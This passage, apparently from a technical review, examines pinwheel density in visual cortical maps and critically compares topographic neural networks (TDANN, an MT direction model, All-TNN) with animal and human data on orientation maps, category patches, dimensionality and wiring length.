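Cortical maps have spectra too wide for them to be random maps with a single wavelength. From tree shrew data, Afgoustidis estimates that the root-mean-square spacing is only 0.82 of the spacing that experimenters use. A Gaussian random map with that spectrum would have $\pi/0.82^2\approx4.7$ pinwheels per squared experimental spacing, and the animals have a third fewer. Schottdorf and colleagues likewise report that randomising the phases of a real map while keeping its spectrum gives too many pinwheels. Cortex's density of π is therefore interesting because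 random maps with such wide spectra have more pinwheels.

### The dispute over the explanation

In *Symmetry considerations and development of pinwheels in visual maps*, Lee, Yahyanejad and Kardar summarise Wolf and Geisel's 1998 argument about how maps develop. Orientation preferences begin weak and random, and waves near the preferred spacing grow fastest. During this early growth the map is a Gaussian random field, so it has at least π pinwheels per squared spacing. After the preferences reach full strength, the map keeps rearranging, and clockwise and anticlockwise pinwheels meet and cancel. They can only cancel in pairs, because the preference turns through 180 degrees on a loop around one pinwheel, which a smooth change cannot undo, while the net turn around two opposite pinwheels is zero. In simulations nearly all the pinwheels eventually disappear, leaving parallel bands of orientation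 preference.

Adult animals have pinwheels, so something must stop them from cancelling. Development might end early, or irregularities in the tissue might trap the pinwheels. Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf (2008), in *Self-Organization and the Selection of Pinwheel Density in Visual Cortical Development*, propose instead that long-range connections between columns stabilise the pinwheels. The stable maps in their model are sums of $n$ waves of one wavelength, where $n$ is roughly $2\pi$ times the range of the connections divided by the column spacing. They calculated an average pinwheel density between 2.9 and 3.2 when $n$ is 8 to 15, approaching π as $n$ grows.

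This theory predicted the value two years before the 2010 survey, which supports it. However, it gets π from the same calculation as above, because many waves with random phases add up to a Gaussian field. We therefore cannot tell from the value alone whether a map arose from long-range interactions or from any other process that yields a random map with one wavelength.

A rival explanation is that the layout of retinal cells determines the orientation map. If a V1 neuron gets its main input from one light-preferring and one dark-preferring retinal cell, the line between them sets the orientation it prefers. Se-Bum Paik and Dario Ringach showed that two slightly mismatched hexagonal grids of such cells would give a regular map, and they reported signs of hexagonal order in tree shrews, ferrets, cats and macaques.

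Schottdorf and colleagues calculated that perfect grids would give $2\sqrt3\approx3.46$ pinwheels per squared spacing, just above the interval for every species. Irregular grids gave higher densities. With the most realistic cell positions, the maps had the same pinwheel density as Gaussian random fields. Lowering that density to 3.42 required a spectrum much narrower than any measured in animals.

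The value of 3.46 depends on a counting rule. In the regular map, each orientation appears twice around one pinwheel in three, and Schottdorf and colleagues count such a pinwheel as two. *Coordinated optimization of visual cortical maps (I) Symmetry-based analysis* (2011) counts it once and gives about 2.6 for the same layout. Counting it as two is better because the slightest irregularity splits it into two ordinary pinwheels, but the choice determines whether the density is above or below π.

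Schottdorf and colleagues conclude that the long-range model is the only known theory that fits all the measurements. Three of them also worked on the 2010 survey, and Wolf helped to devise the model, so this conclusion comes from one side of the dispute. Lee, Yahyanejad and Kardar kept pinwheels stable in another way, by letting the interaction between two neurons depend on whether their preferred orientations line up with the direction from one neuron to the other. But their simulated pinwheels settled into a square lattice, which no cortex has.

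The dispute also concerns the wiring-cost idea behind spatial losses. Durbin and Mitchison's 1990 layouts look much like real maps, but Schottdorf and colleagues report that Wolfgang Keil and Wolf tested a standard model of that kind and found that its pinwheel statistics did not match the animals' under any realistic settings. Looking like a real map is therefore weak evidence for a smoothness principle.

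### When a trained network falls below π

Smoothness and chance would produce three or four pinwheels per squared spacing, so finding that count in a network is weak evidence of anything more. A count clearly below π is more informative because it rules out an isotropic Gaussian random map, but it does not explain why the count is lower.

The obvious possible explanation is that pinwheels cancelled in pairs during training. Neighbouring units differ most around a pinwheel, so a spatial loss falls when two opposite pinwheels meet and vanish. If this happened in the 2024 TDANN, the count should start high and drop during training. Counting pinwheels in checkpoints saved during training would test this.

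A map can also have few pinwheels from the moment it forms, without having lost any. In the model of Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf, each wave can run in either of two opposite directions. The pinwheel density is π when the directions are evenly balanced, but falls as low as 1.36 when most waves run towards the same side, and the map then looks more like parallel bands. *Coverage, Continuity and Visual Cortical Architecture* (2011) also notes that pinwheel density is small for band-like maps and large for patchy ones.

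Errors in measuring the spacing could also substantially lower the measured density, because it depends on the square of the spacing. If researchers underestimate the spacing by 20%, a true density of 3.14 becomes 2.01, which is about the density of the 2024 network. The detection rule used on that network also discards places with inconsistent neighbours, which can lower the count further.

Chance is easier to exclude as an explanation for the network's low pinwheel density. Schottdorf and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the pinwheel density $\rho$ in a patch with an area of $A$ squared column spacings follows $c\,(\rho/A)^{\gamma}$, with $c$ about 1.05 and $\gamma$ about 0.40 across species. The V1 sheet of the 2024 network covers roughly 110 squared spacings, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.25. All five runs had densities at least three standard deviations below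 π.

### Statistics that test more than the count

The simplest improvement is to compare a network's map with random maps that have the same spectrum. Researchers can compute the expected pinwheel density, $\langle k^2\rangle/4\pi$, from the map, or randomise its phases and count again. If the original and randomised maps have equally many pinwheels, the count is no evidence that the layout has any structure beyond smoothness. Cortical maps do show such structure, because they have fewer pinwheels than their randomised versions.

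Distances between pinwheels provide another check. Averaged over the animals, the nearest pinwheel of any kind lies 0.36 column spacings away, the nearest of the opposite sign 0.40, and the nearest of the same sign 0.53. Points scattered independently at the same density would give 0.28, 0.40 and 0.40. Pinwheels of the same sign are therefore farther apart than independent scattering would put them, and a model could have a pinwheel density of exactly π without reproducing this spacing. *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* reports that the real arrangement also differs from that of the singularities in a random orientation pattern.

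A third measure is the exponent $\gamma$, which describes how quickly the density evens out over larger patches. It is 0.5 for independent points, 0.75 for a perfect hexagonal pattern, and 0.36 to 0.48 in the animals. Schottdorf and colleagues combine the density, the three distances and the two constants of the scatter law into a benchmark of six numbers. Their code and data are public, so a topographic network could be tested on all six.

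### Direction maps in area MT

Neurons in MT prefer particular directions of movement. The direction maps in the MT model of Gu and colleagues also have pinwheels, but the preference turns through 360 degrees around these.

The field for direction is $\sum_k r_k e^{i\varphi_k}$, without the factor of 2 used for orientation, because a stripe turned by 180 degrees is the same stripe, while a motion turned by 180 degrees is the opposite motion. In both kinds of map, the phase of the field makes one full turn around a pinwheel, which corresponds to 180 degrees of orientation in V1 and 360 degrees of direction in MT. Gu and colleagues detect pinwheels much as Margalit and colleagues did, but look for a full turn of direction.

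Some animals also have direction maps in V1, and these have breaks because orientation repeats every 180 degrees and direction every 360. A neuron can detect an edge's movement only at right angles to the edge, so its preferred direction is tied to its preferred orientation. As Liu and Robinson (2021) explain in *Mutual Consistency of Multiple Visual Feature Maps Constrains Combined Map Topology*, a full circle around an orientation pinwheel takes the orientation from 0 to 180 degrees and the direction from 90 to 270, the opposite of where it began. The direction must jump by 180 degrees somewhere on the circle, so at least one line of breaks runs out from every V1 pinwheel. A map built on direction, like the one in the MT model, needs no such line.

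The model's task objective is contrastive, like SimCLR, but it pairs two clips from one video of human actions instead of two copies of one photograph. The MT layer has 50,176 units on a sheet of 50 square millimetres. Gu and colleagues tested it with gratings drifting in 16 directions, all at one speed and one stripe width.

| Spatial weight | Direction map | Width of the main tuning peak |
|---|---|---|
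| 0 (contrastive objective alone) | fragmented, with many surplus pinwheels | 61.5° |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | – | as narrow as 49.7° |
| 0.5 | smooth patches with 24 pinwheels in 4 mm² | 68.2° |
| 1.25 | many pinwheels again | – |
| 2.5 | uniform | – |

Gu and colleagues show tuning for a network trained on the spatial objective alone but give no pinwheel count. The uniform map at a weight of 2.5 is the closest indication of what that objective produces, and it is consistent with the loss, which a sheet of near-identical units would largely satisfy. They attribute the smooth map at 0.5 to surplus pinwheels annihilating each other, but they compare networks trained separately at different weights, so they do not show pinwheels cancelling within one network. The count also rises at 1.25, so it does not fall steadily as the weight increases.

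They also argue that pinwheels ensure every small neighbourhood covers all directions. But a rainbow map has no pinwheels and still covers all directions within one column spacing, so coverage cannot fully explain why pinwheels exist.

At a weight of 0.5, 72% of the model's units are direction-selective, compared with about 80% of macaque MT neurons. The median selectivity index is 0.68 in the model and 0.77 in macaques, and the median circular variance is 0.73 and 0.72. Gu and colleagues also report similar tuning bandwidths, 93 degrees for the model and 91 for macaques, but they calculate bandwidth from circular variance, so this is not separate evidence of a match. The tuning curves also differ in shape despite their similar circular variance. The model's units have a second peak for the opposite direction, about 0.3 times as high as the first, which raises their circular variance even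 though the main peak is much narrower than 93 degrees.

The pinwheel comparison is weaker because nobody counted pinwheels in macaque MT. Gu and colleagues instead estimated 4.9 pinwheels per square millimetre by dividing π, the value found in V1 of other mammals, by the square of a 0.8 mm column spacing taken from owl monkeys. A random direction map with a single spacing of 0.8 mm would have exactly the same density, since the formula for zeros is the same for direction as for orientation. A density near 4.9 therefore cannot distinguish an MT-like map from a smooth random one.

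The model's figure of 6 pinwheels per square millimetre comes from one patch of 4 square millimetres, or about six squared spacings. If MT maps vary as V1 maps do, the density in patches of that size has a standard deviation of about 1.2 pinwheels per square millimetre. The difference between 6 and 4.9 would then be within ordinary scatter, as would many other results.

Gu and colleagues also report that the preferred directions of adjacent units mostly differ by less than 20 degrees. They read the map from a grid with about ten bins per unit, after a light blur. If they took the differences between neighbouring bins, many pairs would reflect the same unit, which would almost guarantee small differences.

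## Category patches in the 2024 network compared with human cortex

The 2024 TDANN must produce category-selective patches with the same loss and spatial weight that gave it pinwheels. The patches should appear in its ninth layer, which models VTC and has 25,088 units on a square sheet 70 millimetres wide. Margalit and colleagues compared this layer with the brains of eight people. Lee and colleagues had compared their 2020 TDANN with macaque face patches, but the 2024 study includes no such comparison, so the matches below do not cover ML, AL or the other patches in macaque IT. Mehrer and colleagues, among others, later tested such networks on macaque IT.

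### Localizer pictures, thresholds and patches

The human data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset. According to *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, each of the eight participants looked at 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner, with voxels 1.8 millimetres wide.

To find patches, Margalit and colleagues used the participants' responses to a separate set of pictures, the fLoc localizer, and gave the networks the same pictures. The set has 1,440 greyscale images, 288 in each of five categories: faces (adults and children), bodies (headless bodies and limbs), written characters (made-up words and numbers), places (houses and corridors) and objects (cars and string instruments). The selectivity of a voxel or unit for one category is a t-statistic,

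$$t=\frac{\mu_{\text{on}}-\mu_{\text{off}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{on}}/n_{\text{on}}+\sigma^2_{\text{off}}/n_{\text{off}}}},$$

where "on" means the pictures of that category and "off" means all the others, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the responses, and $n$ is the number of pictures.

The t-value grows with the size of the picture set even if the preference stays the same. With 288 faces, 1,152 other pictures and equal variances, a t of 4 corresponds to a d′ of only 0.26. The same t-value also means different things in a brain and in a network. When Rosenke and colleagues used these pictures in a scanner, people saw them in four-second blocks of eight pictures from one category, and the signal included scanner noise. A network responds to each picture separately and without noise.

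A patch is a contiguous group of strongly selective units. The program smooths the selectivity map, keeps the areas above a threshold, discards regions smaller than 100 square millimetres (about 510 units in the TDANN) and outlines the rest. For the networks, it also discards regions larger than 45 square centimetres, which is most of the sheet.

Margalit and colleagues write that they used the same thresholds for people and models, but their list of settings gives a t of 4 for people, 2 for the TDANN, 8 for the ITN and 10 for the self-organizing map. The three model thresholds correspond to d′ values of about 0.13, 0.53 and 0.66. The TDANN's is lower than the 0.2 that Shi and colleagues required of macaque face cells. Adjusting the threshold to each map is defensible, since t-values from a scanner and from a network are not comparable. But raising a threshold shrinks the patches and can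 split or remove them, so the threshold is a free parameter in every comparison of patch number and size.

### What the task supplies without the spatial loss

In one benchmark, which does not use the units' positions, Margalit and colleagues correlated the selectivity values for each pair of five categories across all units. The ten resulting correlations show, for example, whether face-selective units also tend to be selective for bodies. The researchers then compared the ranking of these correlations in a network with their ranking in a human hemisphere, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

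The controls are again the task-only and unoptimized networks. The other two comparison models are an ITN trained on ImageNet and a self-organizing map that approximates the one Zhang, Zhou and colleagues made, but does not fit the sheet to the shape of human VTC as theirs did.

| | Similarity of response patterns (τ) | Smoothness of category maps | Number of patches | Patch size | Face–body overlap | Face–place overlap |
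|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human VTC | 0.72–0.75 between people | – | – | – | 0.66–0.72 | 0.40–0.45 |
| 2024 TDANN | 0.69–0.73 | like VTC | like VTC | like VTC | 0.63–0.71 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Task-only network | 0.65–0.68 | too low | no clusters | no clusters | no higher than face–place | – |
| Unoptimized network | 0.11–0.14 | too low | no clusters | no clusters | – | – |
| ITN | 0.46–0.56 | like VTC | more than twice as many | like VTC | 0.52 | 0.36 |
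| Self-organizing map | 0.31–0.35 | too high | like VTC | too large | no higher than face–place | – |

At the midpoints of the ranges, ordinary training raises τ from about 0.13 to 0.67, and the spatial loss adds about 0.04. Ordinary training therefore accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total gain. The gain from the spatial loss is statistically significant (p = 0.001) but small. Ten correlations form 45 pairs, and reversing the order of just one pair would change τ by a similar amount (2/45, or 0.044).

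Networks with no cortical sheet support the same conclusion. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that contrastive self-supervised training alone produces units that prefer faces, bodies, scenes and words, and that silencing each group impairs recognition in a different way. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) used a localizer to find face and scene units in self-supervised networks. They then tested these units for the known preferences of the human fusiform face area and the main place region, such as those for curvature and spatial layout. The units reproduced most of these preferences.

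### Number, size and overlap

Smoothness and patches depend on the spatial loss. The task-only network starts from the same pre-arranged positions as the TDANN, but its category maps are less smooth than human ones and contain no clusters. In V1, the pre-arranged positions alone produced about half of the smoothness score.

The smoothness of the TDANN's category maps did not differ significantly from that of human VTC (p = 0.30), and neither did the ITN's (p = 0.10). However, some of the smoothness in the human maps comes from how they were measured and processed. Blood flow changes over a wider area than the active neurons, and the standard processing of this dataset interpolates the images to correct for head movement. A network that matches the measured maps may therefore be smoother than the underlying cortex.

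The TDANN's patches also matched human ones in number (p = 0.99) and area (p = 0.67). The number is a weak test, because the TDANN averages only 1.2 patches, apparently per category. The area depends on the size of the sheet, which the modellers reasonably took from human anatomy. The ITN's patches have no physical area until someone assigns its sheet a size in millimetres.

Any smooth random map breaks into islands when thresholded, just as any smooth random orientation map has pinwheels. The task-only network is not smooth, so comparing the TDANN with it does not reveal how many patches smoothness alone would produce. A useful further control would be to randomise the phases of the TDANN's own selectivity maps and count the patches again.

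The overlap score measures how closely the locations of units selective for two categories match. Margalit and colleagues divided the sheet into squares 10 millimetres wide (49 in the TDANN) and found the fraction of units in each square selective for each category, this time with a threshold of 4 throughout. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two categories' fractions across the squares, the score is $(1+\rho)/2$. It is 1 when the two fractions always rise together, 0.5 when their ranks are uncorrelated and 0 when one always falls as the other rises.

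Faces overlapped more with bodies than with places in all 16 human hemispheres and all five TDANN runs. The TDANN's face–body score falls in the human range, but its face–place score does not. The human face–place scores correspond to correlations between −0.20 and −0.10, so face and place voxels are only slightly opposed across squares. The TDANN's correlations run from −0.72 to −0.48. The ITN, at −0.28, is closer to people on this measure.

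The threshold may contribute to this mismatch. Squares with no face or place voxels raise the correlation, and human VTC may have many of them, while a noise-free network with a threshold of 4 may have few. If so, the network's lower correlation reflects a lack of unselective territory rather than unusually strong segregation of face and place units. Counting the empty squares in both would show whether this is the case.

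### Where the patches fall

The TDANN has patches selective for objects (cars and string instruments), which human VTC lacks. Doshi and Konkle's self-organizing map similarly had a compact cluster for cars that has no human counterpart.

The TDANN also has a large place-selective patch in the middle of the sheet, with face patches on either side. In people, the place region lies on one side of the face regions, and rotating or reflecting the sheet cannot move a central place patch to the edge. Margalit and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch but did not score it, because lining up a square sheet with folded cortex is complicated.

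The position is also odd because the sheet is coarsely retinotopic, so its middle should correspond to the middle of the image. In people, the face regions favor that part of the visual field. The network's training photographs contain no information about how large faces and scenes usually appear to a person. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut got consistent positions for the two by including that information.

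Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, tested five TDANNs on pictures of faces, bodies, hands, tools, other graspable objects and objects too big to grasp. They also scanned 18 people. On the underside of the brain, regions for body parts did not overlap with regions for inanimate things, but on the outer side of the left hemisphere, the regions for hands and tools overlapped.

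In the TDANNs, the overlap score was 0.68 among body parts, 0.74 among inanimate categories and 0.51 between the two groups. Cortinovis and colleagues read this as the animate–inanimate division of the ventral surface. The division is looser than in humans, since a score of 0.51 indicates no spatial relation rather than avoidance. Body-part clusters were also scattered, and their strength varied between runs. The networks showed no sign of the hand–tool arrangement, as hands overlapped with tools (0.59) no more than with other graspable objects (0.594). This is only mild evidence against the TDANN, because Margalit and colleagues built it as a model of the ventral stream. But two ordinary networks, one of them trained to recognise actions, also lacked an action dimension in their responses, so a better spatial loss would probably not produce one.

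### Predicting responses with weighted sums and with single units

The spatial loss might also change what individual units respond to, but the usual regression test did not detect such a change. Margalit and colleagues used weighted sums of the network's units to predict the responses of macaque IT neurons to pictures of objects on varied backgrounds. This was the only use of macaque data in evaluating the late layer. The TDANN predicted the responses about as well as networks without a spatial loss, and the type of training made no difference either.

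Regression predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of units, so it can give the same score to networks whose individual units respond differently. Suppose a brain has two neurons with independent, equally variable responses $a$ and $b$. One network has units that respond as $a$ and $b$, and another has units that respond as $a+b$ and $a-b$. Regression recovers both neurons perfectly from either network. If each neuron is instead paired with a single unit, the correlation is 1 for the first network and about 0.71 for the second.

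Margalit and colleagues therefore matched the units of the VTC layer one-to-one with voxels in the human data, using an algorithm that maximized the average correlation between pairs. They then measured the correlations on 515 other photographs, which all eight people had seen three times, and corrected for the noise in each voxel. The TDANN did substantially better than the alternatives, and its score peaked at a spatial weight of 0.25. *TopoNets* (2025), which introduces a competing spatial loss, reports a correlation of 0.54 for the TDANN in a similar comparison.

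Part of this advantage may arise because a voxel pools the activity of many neighbouring neurons, and a spatial loss makes each unit resemble the average of its neighbours. A unit trained this way could match voxels better without matching single neurons any better.

Strict one-to-one pairing also works poorly even between two people. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model with a brain using the same kind of mapping that best relates one brain to another. In the Natural Scenes data, that mapping was ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. A softer version of one-to-one matching was worse at predicting one person's responses from another's and at telling visual areas apart.

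Since either of two brains can be predicted from the other, Thobani and colleagues ran the regression in both directions. The networks scored about the same at predicting the brain, but their scores differed much more when the brain was used to predict them, with TDANNs at weights of 0.25 and 0.5 scoring highest. In the toy example, a third network with units $a$, $b$ and an unrelated $c$ would predict both neurons perfectly, but nothing in the brain would predict $c$, so the extra unit would lower the network's score in the reverse test.

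The result agrees with the one-to-one test, but the two studies are not fully independent because Daniel Yamins was a senior author of both. Thobani and colleagues also warn that recording only a sample of the neurons may distort the brain-to-model direction of the comparison. A layer whose units vary along few independent dimensions is easier to predict from any source, which could favour a smoother network.

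### Effective dimensionality

Margalit and colleagues measured the number of directions using effective dimensionality, the participation ratio that Jozwik and colleagues had used for the 2020 TDANN. They computed it from responses to 10,112 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, after keeping only the highest response among the copies of each filter. The effective dimensionality of human VTC averaged 16.7.

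| Training | No spatial loss | Spatial weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, relative spatial loss (TDANN) | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| Labelled categories, relative spatial loss | 76.8 | 42.7 |
| Self-supervised, absolute spatial loss | 27.8 | 6.5 |

The TDANN's dimensionality comes closest to the human value of 16.7 but ends below it. It fell from 27.8 to 13.2 as the spatial weight rose, so some weight under 0.25 would presumably have matched the human value exactly. At 0.25, all the layers with sheets had a dimensionality of around 15, and Margalit and colleagues suggest that dimensionality might be similarly stable along the ventral stream.

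Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, dispute that such a dimensionality estimate describes the cortex. They analysed the same dataset, keeping only responses that repeat across presentations and generalise to new images. The variance along successive dimensions fell as a power law over almost four orders of magnitude, and they found no point at which the useful dimensions ran out. They call the dimensionality "ill-defined" and argue that estimates of it reflect the number of images and voxels.

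The comparison of 16.7 with 13.2 is informative only about the strongest dimensions, because weak dimensions barely affect the participation ratio. In one participant, the variance of the $n$-th dimension fell roughly as $n^{-1.6}$. The participation ratio of such a spectrum is 4.4 with a thousand dimensions and 4.5 with an unlimited number. A network could therefore match the human figure while lacking thousands of weak but reliable dimensions. The measured 16.7 is higher than 4.5, perhaps because scanner noise spreads variance over many directions, or because the first few dimensions depart from the power law.

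### Why labelled training gave no patches

Margalit and colleagues also trained the same network, with the same relative loss and a weight of 0.25, to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 labelled categories instead of using SimCLR. The V1 layer changed little, with an orientation smoothness of 0.56 instead of 0.71 and a pinwheel density of 2.07 instead of 2.14. But the VTC layer had no category-selective patches, and the smoothness of its face map fell from 0.44 to 0.09. Margalit told Ramachandran that the team had not expected the training task to matter so much.

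The likely reason is that category training and the spatial loss have opposing effects on the last layers. A classifier benefits from units that respond independently when it must separate 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds. Without a spatial loss, its late layer has nearly three times the dimensionality of the self-supervised network's. A spatial loss weight of 0.25 lowers the classifier's dimensionality to 42.7, still well above the human value, so neighbouring units respond too differently to form a large patch. The V1 layer is less affected because it is far from the labels.

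Training on labels can still produce patches, since the 2020 TDANN and the ITN both learned from labels and developed face clusters. Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it suited the self-supervised network, and it may not have the same effect with a different task loss. A labelled network might form patches at a higher weight, perhaps with a larger drop in accuracy. The comparison therefore suggests that self-supervised learning works better than labels with this particular loss at this weight. The absolute loss did almost as badly as labels, with 0.08 patches on average and a face-map smoothness of 0.13, and the same qualification applies to it.

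### The length of imaginary fibres

If smooth maps exist to save wire, the TDANN should need less of it. Its real connections cannot test this, because a convolutional layer has the same pattern of connections whatever it learns. Margalit and colleagues instead estimated how much fibre a brain would need to link the active parts of neighbouring layers. For layers 8 and 9 the procedure runs as follows:

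1. Present a photograph and find the most active 1% of units in each layer, about 250 units.
2. Group the active units of layer 8 into clusters, and start one fibre at the centre of each. Add clusters until the units lie within about 10 millimetres of a fibre on average.
3. Group the active units of layer 9 into the same number of clusters, where the fibres end.
4. Pair the starting points with the end points so that the total length is as short as possible, and add up the lengths.

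The sheets have no natural position relative to each other, so the researchers laid them edge to edge and averaged over the four possible sides. Total length fell as the spatial weight rose, and it was lower in the TDANN than in the networks trained with labels or with the absolute loss.

Most of this follows from the geometry. Two sheets 70 millimetres wide, lying side by side, have centres 70 millimetres apart, so a typical fibre is about that long wherever it starts. The total length therefore depends mainly on the number of fibres. One fibre is enough if the active units form a compact blob, but covering units scattered evenly over the sheet takes seven or eight, with a total length of more than half a metre. A loss that groups similarly responding units will nearly always reduce the number of fibres, so the result is not independent evidence that cortex has maps in order to save wiring.

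Margalit and colleagues also plotted fibre length against object recognition accuracy, which fell as the fibres got shorter. They conclude that low to intermediate spatial weights, which also produce the most cortex-like maps, give the best balance between the two. But the best balance depends on how much accuracy a millimetre of fibre is worth to an animal, which the model does not specify.

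## Networks without weight sharing: smooth weights and where people recognize objects

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) presents the all-topographic neural network (All-TNN), which does not copy its filters across the image. It therefore needs no sorting before training, and different parts of its sheet can specialise in different parts of the image. This specialisation allowed a new comparison with people, who recognise some objects better in some parts of the visual field than in others.

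### The cost of giving up weight sharing

Take a layer in one dimension, with inputs $x_j$. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, write the convolutional version on the left and the locally connected version on the right:

$$z_i=\sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j\qquad\qquad z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j .$$

In both convolutional and locally connected layers, a unit has nonzero weights only for inputs near its own position. In a convolutional layer, the weight depends only on the offset $i-j$, so unit 10 has the same weight for input 11 as unit 50 has for input 51. In a locally connected layer, each unit has its own weights and can detect whatever is useful at its position. Brains probably work like locally connected layers. Weight sharing would require distant synapses to keep identical strengths, and according to *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*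 (2026), no known mechanism could carry the values between them.

Weight sharing is useful on a computer, though, because it leaves far fewer weights to store and train. Locally connected networks are also less accurate. On three datasets of small images, Pogodin and colleagues found them 7 to 9 percentage points behind convolutional networks of the same design. Showing the networks each image in 16 shifted positions closed roughly half the gap or a little more.

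To remedy this, they brought back approximate sharing through an occasional "sleep" phase, in which lateral connections and a local learning rule pull the weights of regularly spaced units towards their average. Frequent sleep phases nearly closed the gap and also improved the networks' fit to recordings from the ventral stream. Giving up weight sharing therefore makes a network's wiring more realistic, but not necessarily its responses.

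### A loss on neighbours' weights

The All-TNN has six layers, each laid out as a sheet, followed by an output for each of 565 categories. Lu and colleagues arrange the $c$ units at each image position into a square block, $\sqrt c$ units on a side, so 64 units form an 8 by 8 block. They place the blocks next to each other in the order of the image. All the units in a block receive input from the same patch of the layer below, and the next block receives input from the next patch, so the sheet is retinotopic from the start.

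The smoothness loss compares each unit with the one below it and the one to its right:

$$\mathcal L_S=\sum_{l=1}^{6}\frac1{N_l}\sum_{i,j}\frac{d_{\cos}(w_{i,j},w_{i+1,j})+d_{\cos}(w_{i,j},w_{i,j+1})}{2},\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_S .$$

Here $w_{i,j}$ lists the incoming weights of the unit at row $i$ and column $j$, $N_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The list $(1,2)$ has a distance of 0 from $(2,4)$, 1 from $(2,-1)$ and 2 from $(-1,-2)$. Units on one edge of the sheet count as neighbours of those on the opposite edge, so that the loss treats the middle and the borders of the sheet the same way.

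Cosine distance ignores the size of the weights, so a network cannot satisfy this loss by making them all small. In *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, Sander and Hasson (2026) instead penalised the ordinary distance between neighbours' weights. Under strong penalties, their networks shrank the weights rather than aligning them.

Units on either side of a block border receive slightly different patches, but the loss compares their weights as if the patches were the same. This encourages both units to learn the same detector, so order can extend across blocks. Unlike the 2024 TDANN's loss, this one uses no distances in millimetres and no windows, so cluster size depends on the balance between the task and the spatial weight $\alpha$. Lu and colleagues compare weights instead of responses because units tuned to different features can still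 respond together if those features often appear together. *Beyond topography* examines this choice directly.

They trained five networks at each of three spatial weights on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in categories that matter to people. They left out the usual left–right flips, which would have changed the typical positions of objects. The controls, which had the same numbers of units, were convolutional networks and locally connected networks identical to the All-TNN except that their spatial weight was zero.

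| Network | Accuracy | Smoothness score | Typical angle between neighbours' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | 0.34 | 60° |
| Locally connected ($\alpha=0$) | 36.9% | 0.34 | 59° |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=1$ | 34.5% | 1.37 | 29° |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=10$ | 36.0% | 17.2 | 8° |
| All-TNN, $\alpha=100$ | 35.8% | 364 | 2° |

The angles are a conversion from the smoothness score, on the reading that the score is the inverse of the smoothness loss summed over the six layers. (An average over layers could not give 0.34, because cosine distance is never more than 2 and its inverse never less than 0.5.)

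Dropping weight sharing lowers accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and the smoothness loss lowers it by another 0.9 at a spatial weight of 10. At a spatial weight of 100, neighbouring units have almost identical weights, yet accuracy barely changes. This is possible because small differences between neighbours add up across a large sheet. If the weights turn by 2 degrees from each unit to the next, always in the same direction, two units 45 places apart have weights at right angles.

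Lu and colleagues had thought the smoothness loss might improve accuracy by keeping the network from memorising its training images, but it did not. They suggest that the loss is too symmetrical, pulling a useful unit towards a poor neighbour as strongly as it pulls the poor neighbour towards the useful unit.

### Maps without recordings to score them

Lu and colleagues mapped orientation by showing the first layer gratings at eight angles, keeping each unit's best response across phases, and combining the eight responses as vectors. The All-TNN's map was smooth and had pinwheels, and a higher spatial weight produced larger clusters. The locally connected network had a salt-and-pepper map, in which neighbouring preferences were unrelated. Training on natural photographs with a classification task is therefore not enough to produce a smooth orientation map, even without weight sharing. The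 All-TNN's map was absent before training, appeared in the first few passes through the photographs and then changed little, while accuracy kept improving.

The result is weaker evidence about cortex because a first-layer unit's preferred orientation depends only on its weights, so a loss that makes neighbours' weights differ by 8 degrees almost guarantees a smooth map. Smooth maps normally have pinwheels too, and the main text doesn't report a pinwheel density to compare with π.

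Lu and colleagues compare their maps with those of the control networks and describe them as "reminiscent" of primate cortex, but in the main text they do not score any map against recordings from macaques or people. Their data and code are public, so others could calculate the number of pinwheels per squared column spacing and the distances between pinwheels, a measure Schottdorf and colleagues recommend.

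The last layer had clusters of units for faces, places and tools. Lu and colleagues computed each unit's d′ for each category, using 500 pictures per category. To measure cluster size, they assigned each unit to the category with its highest d′ and calculated the average distance from a unit needed to find all three kinds. Clusters were larger at higher spatial weights, while the locally connected network again had a salt-and-pepper map.

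The test is looser than the one Margalit and colleagues used. It has no threshold, so every unit belongs to some category however weak its preference, and any smooth map divided this way will have clusters. The printed formula for d′ also takes the absolute value of the difference between mean responses. A unit that responds at 5 to places and tools and at 0 to faces would therefore count as a face unit, because the difference is 5 for faces and only 2.5 for each of the other categories. The face pictures came from a separate collection, so differences in framing or style may have helped units distinguish them from the other pictures. The test also had no body pictures, so it cannot show whether face and body clusters lie side by side as they do in human VTC.

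### A varied centre and a uniform edge

Preferred orientations in the All-TNN's first layer vary more in the middle of the sheet than near its edges. Lu and colleagues measured this by sliding a window of 8 by 8 units over the orientation map and calculating the entropy of the preferred orientations inside it, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of units preferring orientation $k$. The entropy is 0 if all the units in the window prefer the same orientation and 2.08 if all eight orientations are equally common. In the All-TNN it fell from the centre outwards, more steeply at higher spatial weights. In both control networks it stayed high nearly everywhere.

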